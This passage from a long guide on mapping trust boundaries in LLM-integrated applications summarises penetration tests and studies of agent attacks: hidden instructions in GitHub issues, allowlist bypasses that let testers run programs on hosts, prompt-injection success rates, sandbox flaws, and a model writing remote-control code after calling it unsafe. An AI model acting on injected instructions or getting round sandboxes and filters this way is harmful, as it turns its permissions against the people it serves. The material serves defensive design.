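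Suppose the support assistant's system prompt says to discuss only orders that belong to the customer who wrote the email. The application has no enforcement point for this rule, but the developer may not realise that one is missing, because the sentence makes the boundary look documented. The sentence is also the only record of the rule, and a colleague who shortens the prompt to reduce costs may delete it in what looks like an edit for style.

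DryRun's guide recommends moving policy details out of prompts and into code. A developer who does this has to decide what "belongs to the customer" means for a shared account or a gift, and the code then records that decision. Wickett's company sells security services and he gives no figures, so his account shows only that the habit of keeping such rules in prompts exists. It is unknown how many boundary rules companies keep only in prompts.

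### Text that frameworks add

Programming frameworks can also hide what enters the context, as with the 2,170 tools without descriptions in Shi and colleagues' study. The Python software kit for MCP lets programmers write a tool's description or leave it out. If they leave it out, the kit uses the function's docstring, a comment that explains the code to other programmers. If there is no docstring either, the model receives the tool without a description.

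Shi and colleagues suggest that some developers don't fully understand this mechanism. If so, a programmer could also make the opposite mistake of writing a docstring for colleagues, with details of an internal system, without realising that the kit will put it in the context. The support assistant would then have a source that is missing from the list of sources.

Shi and colleagues think such mistakes may reflect shared habits and templates, because on servers with several inconsistent tools, 66% of the cases were of the server's most common type. The figure is less striking than it seems because nearly half of these servers had exactly two inconsistent tools, and with two tools the most common type must account for at least half the cases even if the types are unrelated.

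### Prototypes that become products

Wickett also says that some teams rush early prototypes into production without adding a layer that enforces policy. This can leave boundaries undocumented because a prototype may not have any boundaries between people to document.

The support assistant might have begun as one employee's experiment on their own mailbox and documents, with that employee as the developer, the only user and the owner of every document. The senders of the emails and the model's provider would already have been separate principals, but the program would have needed no boundaries between employees. Once the company gives the same program to all its staff, the saved notes, the search index and the company's log each become a boundary between employees. As with the Tymshare compiler, the problem comes from a change in who uses the program and what it may access. The code can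 stay the same, so a team that updates its records only when the code changes will miss the new boundaries.

Verreydt and colleagues found that security teams at the Dutch organisations had a backlog of high-risk applications already in use, which left them less time to help with new designs. Some problems the teams found in finished systems were almost impossible to fix. No comparable study has followed LLM-integrated applications from prototype to product, so it is unclear how often these difficulties arise or whether they are more common than with other software.

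### Knowledge divided among several parties

The support assistant's boundaries involve several organisations, and none of them has all the information needed to describe the whole.

| Party | What it can document | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How long it keeps prompts and who can read them | Which documents a prompt came from and who may read them |
| Courier with an MCP server | What its tools do and where they send data | What else is in the assistant's context |
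| Developer | Which sources and tools the assistant combines | The provider's log and the courier's code |
| Staff user | Why they asked and who should see the answer | Which passages the assistant retrieved |

Each party may reasonably expect another to deal with a boundary. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* found that people who relied heavily on outside services such as cloud platforms limited their threat modelling to whether the provider's security features were sufficient, and considered the remaining threats the provider's responsibility. That works well for a threat such as a break-in at the provider's data centre, but badly for a prompt that contains the recall memo, because the provider can keep its log secure without knowing that its own support engineers shouldn't read that text.

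A contract can settle part of this. Harang would prefer that it rule out logging or, failing that, let the customer turn logging off permanently and specify who may read the logs and for what purpose. The developer needs to know which terms the company accepted, because they describe what happens on the other side of a boundary, but the purchasing department may have the only copy.

Responsibility is also split within a company. Wickett blames gaps in the trust boundary on ownership being divided among platform, data, security and product groups, and recommends putting one central group in charge. The Dutch interviews offer more independent support. One specialist told Verreydt and colleagues that a team assuming another team would do something was a bigger problem than teams drawing their diagrams differently. Suppliers also varied in how much security documentation they could provide.

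Some developers pass responsibility for security to users. When Kaur and colleagues asked who decided whether a project had met its security goals, some open-source developers said that its users did or that nobody did. Another developer objected strongly that users don't understand a system well enough to find its threats. This objection applies even more to the support assistant, because a staff member sees a question and an answer but can't tell that a customer's email affected which records the assistant looked up.

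Divided responsibility is the best supported of the causes particular to LLM-integrated applications, because it also leaves boundaries undocumented in ordinary software, and these applications involve more parties. The developer is usually best placed to keep the overall record, since only the developer knows which sources and tools the application combines. The other parties would still have to supply facts about their own systems.

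### What standards and laws require in writing

Well-known guides to secure development from Microsoft, OWASP and the US standards institute NIST all promote threat modelling, as Verreydt and colleagues note, but companies can choose whether to follow them. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems as a technical specification in 2025. These cover threat modelling with regular reviews, an inventory of assets and how they connect, and an audit trail of the system's design. They also include logging changes to system prompts, which would help preserve a rule that exists only in a prompt. The specification is not itself a law, but a customer can require it in a contract.

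The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements, including software, to assess their products' cybersecurity risks, document the assessment and update it as necessary. The technical documentation must also describe the system's architecture, including how its software components feed into one another. In the text as adopted, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents applies from 11 September 2026 and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027, but later amendments may have changed these dates.

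The Act covers products that a company places on the EU market, so it would generally not apply to a support assistant that a company builds solely for its own staff. A software firm that sold the same assistant would have to document it, but the technical file is mainly for the authorities, and the buyer may never see it. An architecture description could also list every component and still miss the most important boundary, because that boundary lies inside a single component, the model, which processes both the developer's instructions and a stranger's email.

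Practitioners disagree about whether compulsory documentation helps. In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, the people who mentioned formal threat modelling worked in regulated industries, which suggests that rules can make companies more systematic. Many of the Dutch specialists expected a mandate in their own organisations to have the opposite effect. They feared that teams would do threat modelling just to comply, and one predicted that developers would stop writing things down. Some of their organisations compromised by requiring threat models only for sensitive or business-critical applications.

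MCP has no built-in check that a tool's description matches its code. Shi and colleagues propose that registries require evidence that the two match before publishing a server, reject clear mismatches, and display each tool's side effects in a standard format. A registry could enforce this by refusing to list servers that fail, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the code or description changed.

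## Why intended boundaries are built wrongly

Developers who know about a boundary can still fail to enforce it because the control they choose depends on a false assumption. In two tests of commercial agents in 2025, for example, the developers had relied on user approval, a list of permitted commands and their company's existing cloud security, and the testers got past all of them.

### Two penetration tests

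In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe two tests their IBM Research team ran on proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had examined open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews made proprietary ones safer.

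The first product helped programmers fix bugs in code stored on GitHub, a site where people share and manage code. Anyone with access to a project's code store, or repository, can report a bug there by opening an *issue*. The assistant handled an issue in four steps:

1. An owner of the repository applied a special tag to the issue.
2. The application copied the repository and gave one or more agents the code, the issue and all its comments.
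3. The agents located the fault and proposed a remedy. A majority vote or another model chose among their proposals, and the application posted the result as a comment.
4. If the owner had also asked for editing, more agents wrote the new code and a model picked the best version. The application posted it as a comment or as a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer reviews before accepting.

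The second product let users of an AI service build chatbot agents and publish them at a public web address. Its tools included a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, and both ran code on the provider's computers.

| | Bug-fixing assistant | Agent-building platform |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers assumed | Someone who can only read code and open issues, or an owner of one repository who wants to reach other repositories or the host | A user with ordinary access to the building tools |
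| Testers' access | The application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy of the system | The tools that the platform offers its users |
| Results | Influenced the proposed fixes, ran their own programs on the host and reached copies of other repositories | Ran their own programs on the host and found certificates, internal addresses and data from earlier sessions |

The testers say having the assistant's code saved them time but wasn't necessary, because an attacker could infer similar information from its replies. The assistant posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before trying a more valuable one.

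Two unnamed products can't show how common these flaws are. But the testers also asked the development teams what protection they had put in place beforehand, so the paper connects the flaws to the assumptions behind them.

### Starting a task as consent to everything

The bug-fixing assistant's developers said that a user who tagged an issue was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". An owner who applies the tag wants a bug fixed, but anyone who can open an issue can write its text, and that text could lead the assistant to run commands unrelated to the bug. The developers treated the tag as consent to those commands too, which let the issue's author use the assistant's permissions and made the assistant a confused deputy.

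The owner could still reject a bad pull request, which gave the repository some protection but did not protect the host. The assistant ran commands while analysing the issue, so an attacker could control the host before the owner had anything to review. The host could also reach copies of other repositories, and the owner of one repository has no right to consent to the exposure of somebody else's.

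A staff member who asks the support assistant for a draft reply has agreed to a draft, not to every lookup that the customer's email might trigger. Approval works as a check only if the person knows which action they are approving and is entitled to approve it.

### A reviewer who sees different text

An owner who read an issue before tagging it would have seen an ordinary bug report. GitHub displays issues as formatted text, and its version of markdown lets an author include text that doesn't appear on the page. The testers hid instructions this way, and the model received them because it was given the raw text.

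Formatted emails create the same problem for the support assistant, because a mail program may not display everything in the message. The application could show staff the raw text, which is tiresome to read, or it could give the model only the text a reader would see. The second option requires the application's conversion to match the mail program's display exactly.

Even a reviewer who sees everything may miss an attack. The testers also wrote issues with false error messages, and when the messages didn't match the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct. Instructions in the issue could then lead it to change its own copy of the code to fit the false error, and it based its proposed fix on the changed copy. To recognise a false error message, the owner might have to investigate the bug, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do.

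### Filters that match the text of a command

The assistant's terminal tool accepted only commands on an *allowlist*. The developers built the list from commands common in benchmark tests, leaving out those they considered dangerous. They also banned certain options for the allowed commands, as well as the symbols that redirect output to a file.

Some allowed commands could start other programs through little-known features. The developers had blocked one option that did this but missed a similar option of the same command. The filter also skipped its list of forbidden commands once it found a match on the allowlist, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to an allowed one. Someone with permission only to open issues could therefore run programs of their choice on the host.

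This filter was a real enforcement point, but it enforced the wrong rule. It checked the command's text against certain patterns, whereas the developers wanted to stop the assistant from doing anything dangerous. Unlike a database handling a parameterised query, the filter was separate from the program that ran the command, and the two interpreted the same text differently.

An allowlist works much better when each entry has a fixed meaning. An order number can only identify an order, whereas some terminal commands are almost programming languages. The assistant also had file-browsing tools, functions the developers had written in advance, and the testers report no comparable flaw in those.

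### Infrastructure meant for ordinary applications

The developers assumed that their company's cloud was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. Outsiders can normally use only the functions that such applications offer, but an agent that writes and runs code can let an outsider do almost anything its host allows. Eykholt and colleagues compare this to an insider whom the attacker controls.

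The cloud's monitoring didn't flag the testers' activity because the commands came from a trusted internal service. The assistant's container could also connect to outside servers, so the testers could control it remotely and use it to reach the storage that held the other repositories.

The agent-building platform had few restrictions because its developers thought of it as a playground. They expected users to add safeguards before putting an agent into production. Yet users could publish an agent directly from the platform, and they could not secure the provider's containers. Stored data also persisted between containers, so one user might have been able to read what another had left.

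The platform's model offered little protection either. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the container, the model identified it as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run custom tools without going through the model, so that route would have stayed open even if the model had refused every such request.

Isolation can also be missing where everyone believes it exists. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into three organisations' real systems during security exercises because Anthropic and its testing partner had not adequately checked their assumption that the test machines had no internet access.

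### Limits that the untrusted side sets

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. It gives little protection if the program can influence those limits. *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes such a flaw in OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. The sandbox could allow writing in whatever folder the model specified, even outside the user's project. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0 by basing the limit on the folder where the user started the session.

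The support assistant would have the same flaw if the model supplied the customer number for a task-limited credential. A developer reviewing a boundary therefore has to check both where its settings come from and whether the code applies them.

### Stages that trust earlier stages

In the bug-fixing assistant, one group of agents located the fault, a second group edited the code based on the first group's recommendations, and another model judged the edits. If an attacker's issue misled the first group, the later agents received the attacker's influence as part of the assistant's own analysis. A majority vote is weak protection against this because every voting agent has read the same issue.

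*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls this *trust inheritance*, meaning that one component accepts another's output without checking it independently. The study lists 41 patterns through which text can gain influence it shouldn't have, and gives a headline rate for 26 of them. Schwarz tested three commercial models between 20 August and 10 September 2025, with 50 or 100 trials per model for each pattern. Each trial used a new session and the provider's default settings.

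| Behaviour tested | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes beyond decoding an encoded sentence in a riddle | 35% | 8% | 24% |
| Treats a field in a data structure as an instruction | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Accepts a rule that the user declares for the session | 32% | 100% | 0% |
| Acts on a planted instruction after a harmless later message | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The riddle test shows how a check can come too early. The sentence was in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, so a filter looking for suspicious words would find none. The models sometimes acted on the sentence after decoding it. When Schwarz presented the same text as a code-analysis task, none of the 300 trials went beyond decoding. An injection detector in the support assistant would have a similar weakness if it scanned an email before the application extracted the text from an attached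 image, so the application would need to check the extracted text too.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a real chain of components fails. Schwarz used text-only sessions without tools and had no benchmark for trust between components, so he inferred it from how single models behaved. Many of the other tests measure whether a model will write harmful code when someone disguises the request, which is closer to jailbreaking. The models are now old, and the large differences between them suggest that a provider's training and filters matter a great deal. Schwarz recommends recording where each piece of text came from and checking it again at every stage, but doesn't test how well this works.

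The penetration test is better evidence of the problem in a working product, because false information in an issue affected the final fix. But it covers only one product, and the paper gives no success rate.

### A later check on whether agents had improved

In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps, to see whether agent security had improved. They argue that OpenClaw is representative because companies often copy or adapt influential open-source agents. But OpenClaw was not one of the two products tested earlier, so differences between it and them may have nothing to do with the passage of time.

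OpenClaw had more defences than the products tested in 2025. It could run tools in containers, scan add-ons for malicious code and restrict who could give it instructions in a group chat. Its developers had also reported formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has certain properties), but they had since withdrawn the material, so the researchers couldn't establish what it covered.

OpenClaw's defaults were weaker. Its main session ran outside any sandbox, usually with all the permissions of the person who had installed it. An injected instruction could in theory make the agent change its own code or settings and turn off its defences. As in the Codex flaw, the program could change the limits that were supposed to restrict it.

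The allowlists also made it easy to write a valid policy that allowed more than the user intended. Rules could apply to the whole installation, one agent, one session or one tool, and the order of precedence among them was complicated. An automated audit may not catch such a policy, because it can compare the policy with general rules but not with what the user meant.

### What approval and filters can still do

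Eykholt and colleagues conclude that user approval isn't a reliable security boundary. But a person reviewing a change can still judge whether it is harmful, which a sandbox doesn't check. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a test in which Codex CLI, running in a mode that doesn't ask for approval, created three harmful configuration files for software installers. One directed the installer to a source the attacker controlled. The sandbox worked as designed, because all three files were in a folder where Codex was allowed to write. A reviewer who saw the unfamiliar address might have stopped the change, although the test doesn't show how often people would notice.

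Approval is more likely to help if the application asks rarely and describes a specific action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs sandboxed commands without asking by default, but a user can still require a prompt for particular commands (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). The support assistant could similarly look up a customer's own orders without asking and request approval for each refund. Ordinary code should copy the amount and recipient from the order record to the approval screen, so that a misleading summary by the model can't hide what the employee is approving.

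Filters can stop accidents and simple attacks, but a filter does harm if passing it removes another protection. In *ParseGap* (2026), Codex CLI's read-only sandbox prevented lasting changes to files in every case tested. When the researchers added rules that allowed certain commands, some matching commands ran without the sandbox. Codex's check for dangerous commands rated nearly all the attack commands as safe, so it wouldn't have asked the user about them. Fogel said in a conference talk covered by Infosecurity Magazine that allowlists had made some attacks easier because the commands the agent needed were already approved. A filter is safer if it can refuse commands but never exempt them from the sandbox.

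Eykholt and colleagues' basic recommendations include filtering, sandboxing, detailed access control and logging. They advise detecting injections in incoming text and checking tool requests against fixed formats and policies. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that detection will fail against attackers who adapt, especially if the application gives them as much feedback as the bug-fixing assistant did. Checks on tool requests don't have this weakness if they test an exact rule.

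Inconvenience also limits how well sandboxes and approval work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects complaints from people who use coding agents. Some had turned off Codex's sandbox entirely because it blocked the graphics processor they needed for machine learning, or because it crashed on their version of Linux. Another user objected that Codex had removed a mode that asked before each edit. These complaints don't show how many people disable their protections, but they are a reason for developers to test boundaries with ordinary work as well as with attacks.

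## Drawing a boundary map step by step

A boundary map shows who can influence and read each part of an application, and what stops them from reaching further. A developer can draw one in eight steps:

1. List the principals.
2. List every source and who can write to it.
3. List every sink, who can read it and what it can change.
4. Draw a data flow diagram with the model in a zone of its own.
5. Mark the places where security assumptions change.
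6. Work out which routes from source to sink need a check.
7. Reduce what the model can reach, then work out the routes again.
8. Record every crossing in a boundary register.

Harang ends his 2024 talk with three pieces of older security advice: identify and analyse the boundaries, trace the data that enters or leaves the application, and give each component only the permissions it needs (*least privilege*). He also says the model should always be inside its own security boundary. The steps for sources, sinks, the diagram, boundaries and permissions follow this advice.

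The rest of the procedure combines existing ideas. The check on routes uses a rule from research on labelling data, and the register resembles the tables in which Trail of Bits lists threats by the zones where a connection starts and ends. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on real projects.

### Listing principals, sources and sinks

Suppose the support assistant runs as an agent, protected only by a staff login and a shared database account. Its principals include the developer, the staff who use it, customers, the people who write internal documents and the model's provider.

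Dehghantanha describes five classes of attacker that are useful for checking such a list: outsiders, people who control content the agent reads, suppliers of its components, insiders, and compromised outside services. Suppliers include the developers of the application's software libraries. They could change the application itself, so no boundary on the map would stop them, and the company should record its trust in them as an assumption. Asking who can read the data adds the order database's administrators to the list, because they can see past queries in its log.

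Each source then needs an integrity level, based on the least trusted person who can write to it. The company might assign 2 if only the developer can write to it, 1 if other employees can, and 0 if anyone outside the company can. Each source also needs a set of permitted readers. In the tables below, "staff" means employees who use the assistant or administer its systems.

| Source | Who can write to it | Integrity | Permitted readers |
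|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer | 2 | Everyone |
| Staff question | The employee asking | 1 | Staff, provider |
| Customer email | Anyone with an email account | 0 | The sender, staff, provider |
| Internal documents | Employees with editing rights | 1 | People on the document's access list |
| Order database | Company systems, and customers at checkout | 0 | The customer who placed the order, staff, provider |
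| Saved notes | Anyone whose text was in the earlier session | 0 | Not recorded |

The system prompt is marked as readable by everyone because Harang warns developers not to expect prompts to stay secret, so it should contain nothing that needs protection. The order database scores 0 because its records include delivery instructions that customers typed, and the table gives a whole record the level of its lowest-scoring field. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let a developer label individual fields, so a dispatch date could score higher than a delivery instruction.

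The provider isn't on any document's access list, so the company has to decide separately whether the provider may receive internal documents. In this example, the company has agreed to share questions and customer data but hasn't decided about restricted documents. Nobody recorded who may read the saved notes, so the safe assumption is that no one may. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) treats unlabelled tool results similarly, blocking any action that depends on a missing label until a trustworthy source supplies it.

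The list of sinks needs to show who receives the data and what they or the application will do with it.

| Sink | What it can change | Who receives the data | Integrity required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database query | Whose records the assistant gets | Staff who can read the database's log | 1 |
| Email reply | What the company appears to promise | The sender of the email | 1 |
| Saved notes | What later sessions treat as fact | Staff | 1 |
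| Provider's log | Nothing in the application | The provider | 0 |

The company chooses the required levels. In this example, it wants nobody outside the company to control a query, a promise or a note. The provider's log only stores text, so it has no integrity requirement. The staff member's screen isn't on the list because this version of the interface displays plain text and can't send anything out.

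A tool that reads and sends data belongs in both lists. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone in a single call. A check that covers only what the agent held before the call would approve the email before accounting for the ledger. The check therefore has to include whatever the tool will read.

### Drawing the diagram and marking its boundaries

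Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to map the real system, including how it builds prompts, uses memory, calls tools, brings in outside data and asks people for approval. For the support assistant, the result might look like this:

```
OUTSIDE      :  COMPANY                                   :  PROVIDER
             :  [Developer]            [Staff member]     :
             :       |                    |       ^       :
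             : system prompt          question  draft     :
             :       v                    v       |       :
    email    : +----------------------------------------+ :  context     +-------+
[Customer] --:>|                                        |-:------------->| Model |
           <-:-|            Application code            |<:--------------|       |
    reply    : |                                        | :  output      +-------+
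             : |                                        |-:-------------> Prompt log
             : +----------------------------------------+ :  copy of context
             :      ^         ^       |           ^       :
             :  passages   records  query       notes     :
             :      |         |       v           v       :
             :  Documents  Order database    Saved notes  :
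```

The arrows show 13 flows, counting notes once in each direction. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* recommends labelling each arrow with its data type and protocol, and leaving out details that don't affect security. It also helps to link each item to the code it represents, as in the diagrams given to experiment participants in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024).

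The colons mark boundaries between organisations. The box around the model marks a different kind of boundary, because the company may trust the provider to run its computers properly without trusting the model's output. All of the model's output has to return to the application code before it reaches a sink, so the company can check it in that code.

Some trust boundaries don't fall on a connection between components. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) treats a trust boundary as the change in security assumptions between sender and receiver, not as the interface between them. For example, the application code joins a customer's email to the developer's instructions inside a single function, so the diagram would show no crossing there unless the developer marked one.

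Employees share the saved notes, so a single line between "staff" and "application" would also hide the boundary between one employee and another. *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog raises a similar question about a service whose clients distrust one another. The clients want the service to keep their data apart, but once they hand the data over, they have to trust the service to do so. The support assistant's diagram therefore needs another boundary at the saved notes, and one at the document store for each group with its own access list.

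### The rule for combining data

The context mixes several sources, so it needs its own integrity level and set of permitted readers. For a context c made from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, they are:

```
I(c) = min I(x_i)     the lowest integrity of any input
R(c) = ∩ R(x_i)       the people permitted to read every input
```

A flow from that context to a sink s needs a further check if either of these is true:

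```
I(c) < integrity required by s
recipients of s are not all in R(c)
```

The rule comes from *information-flow control*, a long-established method that labels data and checks those labels before a program acts. Kravchenko and colleagues combine labels in exactly this way. Costa and colleagues give an example of how the rule applies to readers. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

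Taking the minimum trust level works only if the company can rank the levels. If neither of two departments is more trusted than the other, the map can instead list everyone who could have written to each input. Costa and colleagues combine these lists by taking their union, so anyone who could have written to any input counts as a possible writer of the context.

The rule can be stricter than necessary, because the model may use only one sentence of a long context. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes precise label tracking through a language model as an open problem, and says that for now one can only assume that every input's label applies to the output. A flow that fails the check may therefore be harmless, and the company may allow it, but something other than the model has to make that decision.

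A flow that passes can still go wrong. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can make mistakes even when all its data is trusted. Their labels also don't cover what someone can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant opens a refund case at once for every owner of the faulty kettle, a customer might guess that the kettle is faulty without seeing the recall memo.

### The 24 routes

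The first step is to apply the rule to each source separately. In the table, "I" means the source's integrity is too low for the sink, and "R" means the data would reach someone who isn't a permitted reader.

| Source | Database query | Email reply | Saved notes | Provider's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Staff question | Pass | R | Pass | Pass |
| Customer email | I | I | I | Pass |
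| Internal documents | R | R | R | R |
| Order database | I | I and R | I | Pass |
| Saved notes | I and R | I and R | I and R | R |

Nine of the 24 routes pass and 15 need a further check. Internal documents fail on every route because the table rates them by the most restricted document in the store, the recall memo that only four people may read. A guide that all staff may read would pass on the routes to queries and notes. The route from the order database to the reply fails on readers as well as integrity, because nothing yet ensures that the person who sent the email placed the order.

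A less strict rule would clear more routes. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only that either the agent decided in a trusted context to send the data or every recipient may read it. The first condition treats a trusted user's request to send something as deliberate. In the email column, this rule would clear the staff question, the customer email and the internal documents, leaving two routes to check instead of five (one simple and four more demanding).

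The less strict rule flags two routes instead of five, but it allows some risky replies. If a member of the safety team asks for a reply to a customer, the rule lets the model include the recall memo, because a trusted employee made the request. It also lets the customer's email influence what the company promises, because the customer may read their own words. Costa and colleagues describe requiring both conditions, a trusted request and a recipient allowed to read the content, as the stronger guarantee, and the support assistant's map requires both.

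### How one email affects every later step

The table of single sources is too optimistic for an agent, which keeps adding text to the same context. Suppose a staff member asks for a reply about the late kettle:

| Step | Text added | Its integrity | Integrity of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Staff member's request | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Refund policy | 1 | 1 |
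| 4 | Customer's email | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Order record | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Returns procedure | 1 | 0 |

Up to step 3, the assistant could query the database or save a note without failing the integrity test. From step 4 onwards, every query, reply and note fails it. Adding the returns procedure doesn't help, because trustworthy text can't remove the influence of the email.

The effect can also outlast the session. If the assistant saves a note after step 4, the note has integrity 0, and so does any later context that loads it, even if no customer has written anything in that context. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across requests, similarly gives a value with several sources the strictest confidentiality and the lowest integrity of those sources.

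If all six sources are in the context, the context has integrity 0 and no permitted readers, because nobody recorded any for the notes. All four sinks then fail, so all 24 routes need a further check. This result is correct but not very useful, because it doesn't show a developer where to start. Reducing what the model can reach makes the map more informative.

### Redesigning the order lookup

The company can start with the database query. It can replace the shared account with a credential limited to that task, so that code sets the customer's identity and the model supplies only an order number.

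The two parts of the query now have different integrity requirements. The customer's identity needs level 2, which it has because it comes from the developer's code and never from the context. The order number needs only level 0, because the worst an attacker can do is choose another of their own orders. Costa and colleagues make the same distinction for a tool that sends messages, where the recipient must come from a trusted context but the text may draw on a web search.

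The query also reveals much less to the database's administrators. Before, the model could have copied part of the recall memo into a query, and the log would have kept it. Now the log can show only one of the customer's own order numbers. The model's choice among four orders could still carry two bits of information. The company can reasonably accept this and record the decision.

| How the routes are counted | Need a check before | Need a check after |
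|---|---|---|
| Each source on its own | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| All six sources in one context | 24 of 24 | 18 of 24 |

All six routes to the database now pass, even in the worst case, because the rule no longer depends on what else is in the context. The route from the order record to the reply still needs a check. If code also sends the reply to the address on the customer's account, that check only has to cover integrity.

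The company could also exclude internal documents and saved notes from any session that handles a customer's email. The developer could copy the refund policy into the system prompt so the assistant still has it. That would leave four sources and 16 routes. The eight routes to the database and the provider's log pass, and the eight to replies and new notes need a check. The assistant would lose access to less common procedures, so staff would have to look those up themselves.

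### The boundary register

The register turns the map into a list of things someone can test. Each row describes one crossing, or several that share a rule and an enforcement point. This sample shows the assistant partway through the redesign, with invented dates.

| Crossing | Rule | Enforcement point | Owner | Test | Last tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff member to application | Only logged-in support staff may ask questions | Company login | Support tools team | Send a request without a session | 1 October 2026: passed |
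| Document index to context | Passages must be ones the employee may read | Permission filter in the search code | Search team | Search for the recall memo from a sales account | 1 October 2026: passed |
| Model to order database | Only the identified customer's orders | Database view and task-limited credential | Orders team | Request order 5820 while handling order 4417 | 2 October 2026: passed |
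| Model to customer | Replies go only to the address on the account | Code that sets the recipient | Support tools team | Put a different reply address in an email | 2 October 2026: passed |
| Model to customer | Replies contain nothing from staff-only documents | None yet | Support tools team | Ask for a reply with a marked document in the context | 2 October 2026: failed |
| Model to saved notes | No free text derived from emails | None yet | Support tools team | Ask in an email for a note about refunds | 2 October 2026: failed |
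| Context to provider's log | No restricted documents | None yet | Not assigned | Look for a marked phrase in a test prompt | Never |

The rows without an enforcement point are the most useful. People can look at a diagram with an arrow from the model to the saved notes and not notice that nothing controls it, but an empty cell in the register is hard to miss. An instruction in the system prompt shouldn't count as an enforcement point, because it can't block an action.

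Each test should try to break the rule and have an expected result, so that someone who didn't write the code can run it. A pass is stronger evidence for the database rule than for a rule that relies on the model's judgement, because code applies the database rule the same way to every order.

The owner should be a person or team that can change the enforcement point. For the provider's log, that might require both the purchasing department, which knows the contract, and a programmer who can keep restricted passages out of the prompt. If neither agrees to own that row, the company has found a case of divided responsibility before it causes a leak.

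A register is useful only if the team keeps it up to date. While a system is changing, Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) recommends updating the trust zones, the possible attackers, the connections between zones and the assumptions that affect security, rather than every table from a security review. A list of every component can wait until the design is stable. The team can store the register beside the code so that programmers update both in the same change. It should restrict access to the register, because a list of missing controls would help an attacker.

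### Choices the diagram can't show

A data flow diagram shows which flows are possible, but not the order an agent will use them in. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* divides applications into four levels by how freely the model can choose the next step. If the sequence is fixed or has a limited number of branches, a developer can list every path and sometimes reorder the steps to keep untrusted data away from a sensitive tool. Once the model can loop, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of calls. The support assistant has four tools (document search, order lookup, note saving and email), so a session of ten calls could follow more than a million sequences.

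The map lists each route once, regardless of the order in which routes are used, so it has 24 entries whether the session has two steps or 200. It assumes the worst case, in which the model may call any tool it has, with any arguments the code accepts, after reading any source. Some of its warnings are therefore about routes that may never occur.

Recorded traces can reveal crossings that are missing from the map. For each session, the application can log which sources entered the context, which tools ran and where their output went, using identifiers instead of confidential text. If a trace contains a crossing that isn't in the register, the map is wrong and the crossing needs a row. A route's absence from a month of traces is a poor reason to delete its row, because attackers may not have tried it yet.

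### Are data flow diagrams precise enough?

Sion, Yskout and colleagues (2020), in *Security Threat Modeling*, argue that data flow diagrams are too imprecise to be the only basis for a security analysis. They accept that the notation is easy to learn, works with any technology and lets a team add detail gradually. Their objection is that so much of the necessary information remains outside the diagram, where people may forget it or interpret it differently. They identify four gaps:

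- *Security concepts.* The diagram has no standard way to show a control, and people use its trust boundaries to mean different things.
- *Data.* A label on an arrow doesn't show how sensitive the data is, or whether the receiver treats it as information or as code.
- *Layers.* An arrow marked "encrypted" doesn't show which lower layer provides the encryption or what happens if it fails.
- *Deployment.* The diagram doesn't reliably show which computers run each process, which affects who can attack it.

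The gap concerning data matters most for a language model. Sion and colleagues give the example of an SQL query, which looks like any other flow on a diagram even though the database executes it. An arrow from the support assistant's application to its model has the same problem, because it doesn't show that a customer's email may act as an instruction.

They propose a dedicated modelling language with several consistent views of the system, but acknowledge that a richer language would be harder to adopt and that one language may not suit every project. The Shostack + Friends Blog recommends their paper but objects to asking whether diagrams are "enough", because different organisations need different amounts of detail. The objection is fair, but it doesn't address the point that two people can read the same diagram differently.

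Shostack and Sion later proposed a compromise with three co-authors in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis* (Faily, Scandariato and colleagues, 2020). They warn that adding more meaning to the diagrams could make them too complicated for people to adopt. They keep the diagrams simple and use additional information around them to find flows that untrusted data could affect.

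The boundary map similarly records the integrity and readers of each source in its tables and the controls in its register, which covers much of what Sion and colleagues found missing about data and security concepts. It covers less about layers and deployment. The rule for the order database, for instance, depends on the database applying its views correctly and on the login identifying the right person. The company should write down such dependencies as assumptions, because neither the diagram nor the combination rule shows them.

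### When to review the map

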